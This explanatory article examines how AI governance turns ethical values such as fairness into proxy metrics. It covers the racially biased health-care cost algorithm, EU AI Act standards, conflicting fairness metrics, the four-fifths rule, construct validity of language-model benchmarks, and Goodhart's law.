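# Proxy metrics for ethical values in AI governance, and how they distort what they measure

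## How ethical values become numbers in AI governance

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, audits and company policies that control how organizations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it starts from ethical values such as fairness, privacy or human agency. Nobody can observe these values directly, so regulators and companies use numbers in their place, such as the share of women among the applicants a hiring tool recommends. Such a number is called a *proxy metric*. An inspector can check it, and a rule can attach a penalty to it. But it can also fail to reflect the value it stands for, as in a well-documented case from American health care.

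### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Large US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick out the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its program and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

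The software did not use race as an input, yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

The problem was what the software predicted. Its developers needed a past outcome to train it on, and no database records medical need as a single figure, but insurance claims record spending. The developers therefore trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

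The software predicted cost well, and equally well for Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the median score, they cost $5,147 and $4,995. A check of the cost predictions for racial bias would have found almost nothing wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. All of them had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes: poverty, transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Because Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to cost the same, software that ranks patients correctly by cost will rank Black patients below equally ill White patients. More accurate prediction would not have helped, because a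 perfect forecast of spending reproduces the whole gap in spending.

To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly attribute that rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a working tool has to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the replacement separately by training new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted cost, and nearly double that, 26.7%, when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

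The model of chronic conditions was modestly less accurate at identifying costly patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5% for the cost model's top group. Human judgment did little to correct the original score. The patients who entered the program were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been enrolled at random within each band of scores.

### From a value to a consequence

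Measurement theory, the study of how people assign numbers to the properties of things, has terms for what went wrong. A *value* is what a rule or policy exists to protect, in this case care for those who need it. A *construct* is the value in a form precise enough to measure, though nobody can observe it directly. Here the construct was medical need, and the proxy metric was predicted cost. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a metric measures the construct it is named after. Predicted cost had some validity as a measure of need, since sicker people cost more on average, but it was a poor way to compare Black patients with White ones. It was also a *target*, a proxy metric on which a reward, a penalty or a permission depends, because a place in the program depended on it.

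Fairness goes through the same steps. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a tool that screens job applicants, 100 in blue shoes and 100 in red. In this example, employers have historically discriminated against people in red shoes. Fifty of the applicants in blue and 20 of those in red are qualified.

The value of fair treatment for applicants is too vague to test as it stands. The law does not supply a settled definition either, and Davis and Schwemer call the legal meaning of fairness unclear in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026). Somebody therefore has to choose a construct. It could be that both groups receive recommendations at the same rate, or that qualified applicants have the same chance of a recommendation whatever shoes they wear.

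Each construct then needs a metric. For equal rates, a common choice is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose the tool recommends 40 blue-shoe and 16 red-shoe applicants, all of them qualified. The selection rates are 40% and 16%, and the impact ratio for red shoes is 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. For equal chances among the qualified, the natural metric compares 40 out of 50 with 16 out of 20. Both come to 80%, so there is no gap at all. (In a real company "qualified" would need a proxy of its own, such as managers' ratings of past hires, and that proxy could carry the old discrimination with it.)

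A metric can be used to pass or fail a system only once somebody sets a *threshold*. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb used in the United States, an impact ratio below 0.8 is treated as evidence of adverse impact. The tool falls far below that threshold, even though it scores perfectly on the other metric. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed measures of AI ethics in the computing literature and found that many lack guidance on where to set a meaningful threshold, which leaves the decision to whoever applies the measure.

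The last step is the consequence a rule attaches to being on the wrong side of the threshold, such as an investigation, a fine, or a ban on selling the product. The consequence makes the metric a target and gives the company a reason to care about the 0.4 itself, whether or not it agrees with the choice of construct that produced it.

### Where the rules ask for numbers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Article 9 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to test them against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but does not specify what these should be.

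Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, and the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Under the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to the published standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the EU had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

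The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act dated July 8, 2026, delays the duties for high-risk systems and cites the late standards among its reasons. The duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit, were due on August 2, 2026, but now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the European Parliament gives the date as August 2, 2028.

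The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is a draft. The German standards institute's listing, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates the English version to November 2026, and Napolitano reports that public comment opened in October. Under the draft, a provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It then chooses and justifies a metric for each risk and sets its error tolerances before testing. The results go into a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation, which is available to the authorities but not to the public. The companion draft on risk management is similar. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. European law thus calls for numbers but largely lets the provider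 choose them. Napolitano adds that for most of the stand-alone systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

The bias draft requires testing of a system's data and output but only recommends testing of its real-world outcomes. This matters because, in the hospital case, checking the health-care software's output against the costs it was built to predict would have found little bias. Researchers found the disparity when they looked at how ill the patients were.

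The main general document on AI governance in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organizations identify risks under Map, then assess and track them under Measure. Rismani and colleagues interpret both the framework and the AI Act as emphasizing measurement protocols, thresholds for unacceptable behavior and continued monitoring. Some laws go further and require a *bias audit*, in which a party independent of both the user and the vendor assesses how a tool's results differ between groups. New York City requires one for certain automated hiring tools.

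Some official instruments do not use numeric scores. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* concerns a questionnaire for certain organizations that must assess how their use of high-risk systems affects people's rights. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a related Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers. The researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights, so a good rating on privacy cannot offset a bad one on discrimination.

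### Why governments want numbers

The most obvious reason to express ethical values as numbers is to compare systems. An authority that oversees hundreds of hiring tools cannot assess the fairness of each from scratch, and a buyer choosing between two vendors has the same difficulty. Burcu Esmer and N. Bugra Ozel call for a standardized and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026). Standardization is important because two vendors may publish figures that nobody can compare if each provider picks its own metric, as the European draft on bias allows.

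Numbers also limit discretion. A company that sees its test results first can usually find a threshold that it passes, and the duty to set thresholds beforehand prevents this. A public threshold binds officials too, since they would have to explain why they cleared one firm and penalized another with the same score. The discretion that remains moves to the people who write the standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to be more open about how the standards are written. According to a document on a complaint to the European Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical ones.

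Numbers can also provide evidence of discrimination that individuals cannot see. A woman who never sees a job ad has no way of knowing that men did. The campaign group Global Witness tested how Facebook delivered job ads that did not target either gender. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of those who saw ads for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw ads for mechanics. After the investigation, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in February 2025 and France's equalities regulator in October 2025 both found the ad delivery discriminatory. These are equality bodies, not courts, but a court faces the same problem of proof, because a pattern across thousands of people is hard to show without numbers. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested in an ad. The figures did not settle what fairness requires, but they gave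 both sides an agreed kind of fact to argue from.

The hospital study also shows how metrics can help. Obermeyer and colleagues used other metrics, such as counts of chronic conditions and laboratory results, to discover that one metric had failed. They could do this because the hospital had recorded patients' race. In European law, Regulation 2026/1744 now describes bias detection and correction as a "substantial public interest" and allows more providers and users of AI to process sensitive personal data for this purpose, in exceptional cases and under safeguards.

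The case for measuring is strong, and the hospital's mistake was in one respect easy to fix. The gap between cost and need existed before any decision depended on the score, so a better proxy would have narrowed it. Metrics in regulation face a further problem, because the companies being measured can see the metrics and adapt to them. Once sales and fines depend on a number, it may stop tracking the value it is meant to represent.

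The other question is what happens to values that nobody has a good way to measure. The AI Act bans harmful manipulation, but it sets no score for *human agency*, a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting on their own beliefs and values. A compliance team that must pass a bias test by December 2027 has an obvious reason to spend its time and budget on that test first.

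## What fairness metrics count, and whether it is fairness

A company that must test a tool for bias can choose among several standard metrics. For nearly all of them, the company divides the people its tool has judged into groups, usually by sex or race, and checks whether some proportion is the same in each group. The result can depend on which proportion the company picks. For example, the tool for applicants in blue and red shoes passed one comparison and failed another.

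### Four comparisons of the same decisions

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that 50 of the men and 40 of the women could do well. A screening tool selects 50 men and 40 women for interviews, but it mistakenly selects some who are unqualified and rejects some who are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 32 |
| Qualified and rejected | 10 | 8 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 8 |
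| Unqualified and rejected | 40 | 52 |

*Selection-rate parity*, which computer scientists also call demographic or statistical parity, holds when the tool selects the same share of each group. Here it selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women, so parity fails. The impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

Another approach is to compare mistakes. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects:

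FNR = qualified and rejected / all qualified

FPR = unqualified and selected / all unqualified

A tool has *equal error rates* if its false negative rate is the same for every group and so is its false positive rate. In the example, the false negative rate is 20% for both men (10/50) and women (8/40). The false positive rate is 20% for men (10/50) but 13.3% for women (8/60), so an unqualified man is more likely to get an interview than an unqualified woman.

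A recruiter who receives the list of selected applicants may care more about how many of them are any good. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is that share:

PPV = qualified and selected / all selected

The tool's predictive value is 40/50 = 80% for men and 32/40 = 80% for women, so it has *equal predictive value*. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the same metrics, as "error rate balance" and "predictive parity", for tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. These tools "select" people by classing them as high-risk, so selection is a burden and a false positive hurts the person selected.

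In real hiring, much of the table would be blank because employers seldom find out how the applicants they rejected would have performed. Without that information, nobody can calculate a false negative rate. Calculating selection rates requires only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) uses only metrics of this kind because it does not assume that anyone knows the true outcomes. Hiring rules probably use selection rates partly because they are easier to calculate.

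### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination. The EEOC and other federal agencies adopted guidelines on employee selection on August 25, 1978 (EEOC, *Questions & Answers*). Under the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, enforcement agencies "generally" use a threshold of 0.8 to decide whether a gap is evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If it had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

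The rule holds only "generally" because the guidelines list exceptions in both directions. A gap smaller than one-fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting program brought in an unusual pool of candidates.

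Sample size shows why the exceptions are necessary. If a tool favored neither sex, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 50 of 100 men against 40 of 100 women about 16% of the time. If the tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the ratio would still be 0.8, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries. An employer that selected 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women would have a ratio of 0.96, well above 0.8, yet chance would produce that gap only about once in 200 tries.

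For this reason, courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022). A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The parties first have to settle whom to compare. If women claim that a fire department kept them out of jobs in Brooklyn, the relevant population could be Brooklyn or all of New York City, and the choice changes the statistics. An employer whose statistics show a disparity can then defend its practice as a business necessity. Similarly, under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing that it predicts or represents performance on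 the job, and an employer choosing between equally valid procedures should use the one with less adverse impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how these requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI.

Software has dropped most of this. Watkins and colleagues show how computer scientists turned the rule into a formula named "disparate impact", which flags any ratio of 0.8 or less and divides by the majority group's rate instead of the highest rate. The tool in the example passes under the EEOC's wording but fails under this formula. Six of the seven fairness toolkits they surveyed suggested a threshold of 80%, and users had downloaded the toolkits at least 600,000 times by February 2022. One of them, Aequitas, recommended a range of 0.8 to 1.25 for other metrics too, including false positive rates. The tool in the example would also fail that check, because 13.3/20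 is 0.67.

The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. The example tool rejects 50% of the men and 60% of the women, so the ratio of rejection rates is 0.83, while the ratio of selection rates is 0.8. The gap can be much larger for a very selective job. If an employer takes 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.5, while the ratio of rejection rates is 0.99.

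Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines that contain the rule and has sent its proposal to the White House for review. Toolkits and other laws would still use the impact ratio.

### Why the metrics conflict

The example tool has the same predictive value and false negative rate for men and women, but different false positive rates. This follows from arithmetic that Chouldechova published in 2017.

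Take any group of N people, and let p be the *base rate*, the share of the group that is qualified. There are pN qualified people, and the tool selects (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Among everyone it selects, a share PPV is qualified and a share 1 − PPV is not, so for each qualified person selected there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying gives the number of unqualified people selected. Dividing that number by all the unqualified people, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

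FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal, but the first differs unless the groups also have the same base rate. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the men's base rate of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. The women's base rate of 0.4 gives 13.3%, as in the table. If only 20 of the 100 women were qualified, their rate would be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%, and an unqualified man would be four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified woman.

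The same calculation gives each group's selection rate, p × (1 − FNR)/PPV. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in the original example and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when only 20 women are qualified. A tool that treats both groups alike by these two measures will fail the four-fifths rule whenever one group's base rate is less than four-fifths of the other's.

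The only exception besides equal base rates is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, and real tools do make such mistakes. Without them, PPV is 1, the middle factor is zero, and so every group's false positive rate is zero. Napolitano's imaginary tool made no such mistakes, which is why only its selection rates differed.

Chouldechova's formula explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be classed as high-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score had the same predictive value for both groups. Both were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal predictive value and equal false negative rates,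 those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which raises their false positive rate further.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about three conditions for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. *Calibration* requires that, in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to be positive cases, and likewise for every other score. The two *balance* conditions require that the average score be the same in both groups, first among positive cases and then among negative cases.

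Simple algebra shows why these conditions clash. Let x be the average score of negative cases and y the average score of positive cases. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this only if x = 0 and y = 1. Every negative case then scores 0 and every positive case scores 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

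The result applies to any method, whether software or a panel of human recruiters. But a tool can still satisfy any one of the conditions, and when base rates are close, the remaining gaps may be too small to worry about. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.48, the false positive rates in the hiring example would be 20% and 18.5%.

### Choosing a metric means choosing a view of fairness

Mathematics shows that the fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied, but not which one to give up. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about values that the two sides argued in statistical terms. Equal predictive value ensures that a score means the same thing to a judge whoever the defendant is. Equal error rates ensure that people who would behave the same way run the same risk of a mistake. Choosing one means deciding whose complaint counts for more,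 and Jacobs and Wallach object that the mathematics hides that choice from the people it affects.

In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) spell out the moral assumptions behind two fairness metrics. Anyone who enforces selection-rate parity treats the groups as equally deserving on average, whatever their recorded qualifications, while enforcing equal error rates means treating only people with the same recorded outcome as equally deserving.

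Which assumption is reasonable depends on why the base rates differ, and an auditor cannot learn that from the data alone, because different causes can produce the same table. If only 40 of the women are qualified because earlier employers refused to train them, equal error rates would carry that injustice into new decisions, and there is a good argument for parity. If "qualified" means "received a high appraisal" and managers underrate women, the figure of 40 is wrong, and so are the error rates that depend on it. If the difference comes from free and informed choices about careers, many people would see nothing unfair in a 10-point gap.

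It also matters whether selection benefits the people selected. A job interview benefits nearly everyone who gets one, but Weerts and colleagues point out that a loan harms a borrower who defaults. A bank that equalized approval rates across groups by lending to more people who cannot repay could leave the group it meant to help worse off.

All the metrics discussed so far compare groups. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that fairness is about individuals, and requires treating similar people similarly. This approach can capture unfair treatment of one person that a group average would hide, but somebody must define "similar". Jacobs and Wallach argue that this definition is as contested as fairness itself, and that papers on the subject often play down the difficulty.

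These disagreements matter in practice when a company chooses its own metric, as the draft European standard on bias allows. The maker of the example tool could report its predictive value, which is 80% for both sexes, and truthfully say that it found no gap.

### Testing the impact ratio for validity

Once a regulator has chosen a view of fairness, it can ask how well a metric measures fairness in that sense. If fairness just means equal shares, the impact ratio measures it almost by definition. The EEOC's guidelines, however, use the ratio as evidence of whether a hiring procedure puts an unjustified barrier in front of a group, which is harder to observe. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, four of which are especially useful here, and stress that validity is a matter of degree.

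*Content validity* is the extent to which a metric covers all of the construct and nothing else. The impact ratio leaves out qualifications, so it would be 0.8 whether the tool had selected the 40 qualified women or drawn 40 women by lottery. It also leaves out people who never applied, although the guidelines' exception for discouraged applicants partly makes up for this.

The impact ratio can also leave out most of what a tool does when the tool gives scores. Calculating the ratio then requires a cut-off, and New York City's rules use the median. Filippi and colleagues describe two groups whose scores both center on 50 but spread out differently. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the standard deviations are 2 and 18 points and the employer interviews only people who score above 60, about 29% of the widely spread group get through and almost nobody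 in the other group does. They also examined data from a recruitment company with 77,460 candidates, ten scoring models and an actual cut-off of 50. In four of 20 combinations of model and characteristic (sex or ethnicity), the ratio at the median and the ratio at the actual cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8. In three of those four, only the ratio at the actual cut-off was below 0.8, so an audit using the median would have missed the problem.

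*Convergent validity* is the extent to which a metric agrees with already validated measures of the same construct. For discrimination, one candidate is an audit that uses applications identical except for the name. A tool that ignored names would pass this audit, yet its impact ratio could be 0.4 if the groups' base rates were 0.5 and 0.2. Agreement can also mislead when measures share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably match those of other tools that rely on arrests, because all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

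A metric has *predictive validity* if it predicts things that ought to be related to the construct but weren't used to calculate the metric. Jacobs and Wallach cite the health-care software as a failure because Black and White patients with the same predicted costs were not equally ill. An employer could run a similar check on a low impact ratio. If its hiring test holds women to a higher standard, women who barely pass should do better in the job than men who barely pass. If they don't, the low ratio may have another cause, such as a difference between the applicant pools.

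*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the metric. The Trump administration's case against the EEOC's guidelines is partly about such consequences. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines violate the Constitution, in part because they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making" (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The guidelines let an employer keep a test with a low ratio if it shows that the test is valid for the job. But validity studies cost money, and adjusting the numbers may be cheaper, so the worry about pressure is reasonable even for someone who rejects the constitutional argument. The guidelines also have a good consequence, because a low ratio gives an employer a reason to find out whether its test measures anything the job requires.

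The impact ratio does badly on content, and how well it does on the other three aspects depends on circumstances. It is useful as a warning that a procedure may be unfair, but it does not reliably measure how fair the procedure is.

### Benchmarks for language models

The same questions apply to chatbots and other systems built on language models. Developers usually test these systems with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers justify benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 benchmarks that met the study's criteria.

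The benchmarks' creators defined what they were trying to measure in 78.2% of cases, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, because these benchmarks targeted notions such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Using questions from established exams can also distort results. Examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on their questions is a poor guide to its arithmetic with larger numbers.

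The percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also excludes tests that companies run privately. Still, a regulator setting a threshold on a published benchmark would often have little evidence of what the score measures.

Weak statistics are a particular danger for fairness, because differences between groups can be small next to the random variation in a model's answers. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in an early draft of their own paper, *AgentFairBench*. They gave language models invented job applications, loan applications and medical cases, identical except for a name that suggested one of six combinations of race and sex. They then compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups with the gap between two runs of the same case.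 The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so almost all of the effect would have appeared without any bias.

With the corrected method, two reasonable tests gave conflicting results on 7,909 decisions by four models. In two of the model-and-task combinations, the groups' scores were widely spread but in no consistent order. In four hiring combinations, the order was consistent but the spread was tiny, and names suggesting White men scored lowest. Impact ratios have a similar weakness when there are many groups. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, and with more groups, one is more likely to have a high rate by luck.

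### Invalid from the start, or invalid under pressure

The hospital's cost score was a poor measure of need from the start. Other metrics work tolerably well until people have a reason to change the number, and critics often treat the two faults as the same.

Many American school districts use "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The measure was too erratic, since nobody's teaching changes that much in a year and there is no sign that Clifford had manipulated anything. Separately, once districts used such scores to decide on money and jobs, schools manipulated them and teachers began to "teach to the test". That would have been a problem even if the scores had been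 accurate.

The two faults need different remedies. Researchers can detect an invalid metric by comparing it with other data, and replace it before anyone relies on it. But a validity study done in advance cannot show how people will respond once their jobs or sales depend on the result, and a better metric may also become distorted under that pressure. The impact ratio has both faults. It always ignores qualifications, and an employer trying to pass can raise it without removing any barrier, for example by selecting fewer men. Weerts and colleagues add that software often automates the pursuit of a metric, because developers write a fairness metric into an algorithm as a condition it must satisfy. A metric that is useful for checking an algorithm's decisions may be a poor rule for making them.

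### What an imperfect metric can still reveal

Counting is still useful to auditors because it can reveal a pattern that no single applicant could see, as it did with the Facebook job ads. With AI, the employer may not see the pattern either. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated tools can turn away qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows regards disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold such systems to account. An impact ratio is well suited to this because auditors need only two selection rates to show that a tool's results need explaining, without access to the software or a theory of how it works.

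The reply is strongest when a bad number leads agencies to investigate. It is weaker when they take a good number as a reason to look no further, which the guidelines allow. If a hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, federal agencies will usually not examine its separate stages. Suppose a screening test passes 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the interviewers then hire 30 of each. The final hiring rates are equal, a ratio of 1, so agencies would usually not ask why the test rejected 70 women and only 40 men.

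Missing data can also conceal discrimination. Under the guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required records if the employer also has fewer workers from a group than the labor market would suggest. The federal government may soon have less data to work with. The EEOC voted on July 21, 2026 to scrap the EEO-1, a report in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workers by job category, and took public comments until August 24. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to defend it. The EEO-1 is even cruder than the impact ratio, since it counts the people a company employs and not the people it turned away. But agencies can use it to decide which companies to ask for hiring records.

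## Goodhart's law: four ways a metric comes apart from its value

When an employer under pressure raises its impact ratio without making its hiring fairer, the ratio becomes a worse guide to fairness. This problem is usually called *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a metric to stop tracking its construct once it becomes a target.

### Three versions of the law

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. That amount can be defined in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the definition that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the definitions the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to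 collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade from evaluations of social programs. Under *Campbell's law*, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Where officials judged the police by this rate, the statistics became less accurate and justice became worse, because a burglar could earn a lighter sentence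 by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some that he had not committed.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example is the upper second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes between students.

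Goodhart's version is about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and income, and does not require anyone to cheat. Campbell's version is about people under pressure, and adds that the activity itself can get worse, for instance because people neglect whatever the indicator leaves out. Strathern's version covers measures of every kind and allows for no exceptions or degrees, whereas Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell wrote "the more".

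### Four mechanisms

None of these statements explains how the relationship between a metric and its goal breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, using a simple model in which a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a metric. The regulator therefore permits anything that scores at or above a threshold, as in the four-fifths rule.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because an imperfect metric combines the value with some error, so selecting for a high metric also selects for a high error. Suppose a vendor trains ten versions of a hiring tool and tests each on its own sample of 100 men and 100 women. In the long run, every version would select 50% of men and 40% of women, so the true ratio of women's selection rate to men's is always 0.8. The measured ratios will vary by chance, and the highest of the ten will typically be about 1. A vendor that picks that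 version and reports its test result will falsely claim, perhaps in good faith, that the tool selects men and women at equal rates.

The sign of this mechanism is a drop in the score when somebody measures it again on new applicants. But a new sample will not expose an error that repeats itself, such as the gap between cost and need in the hospital's software. To find that kind of error, an auditor has to check the top scorers against a different measure of the same construct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because statistical methods can estimate how far to discount a high score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the original law was about this mechanism at all. That is a fair historical point, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussions.

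*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the metric to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose a bank measures the fairness of its lending by the gap in approval rates between two groups, and it approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from the other. Raising the lower rate to 45% might make lending fairer by reaching creditworthy people whom the bank had overlooked, but raising it to 60% might also bring in many people who will default and be worse off for it.

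Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why extremal Goodhart happens. The regulator may have relied on a simplified relationship that was accurate only within the observed range, or the world may work differently beyond some boundary, as wind does above a certain height. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures often happen abruptly. Regulators can check for this risk by seeing whether the score lies outside the range in which anyone has compared the metric with the construct.

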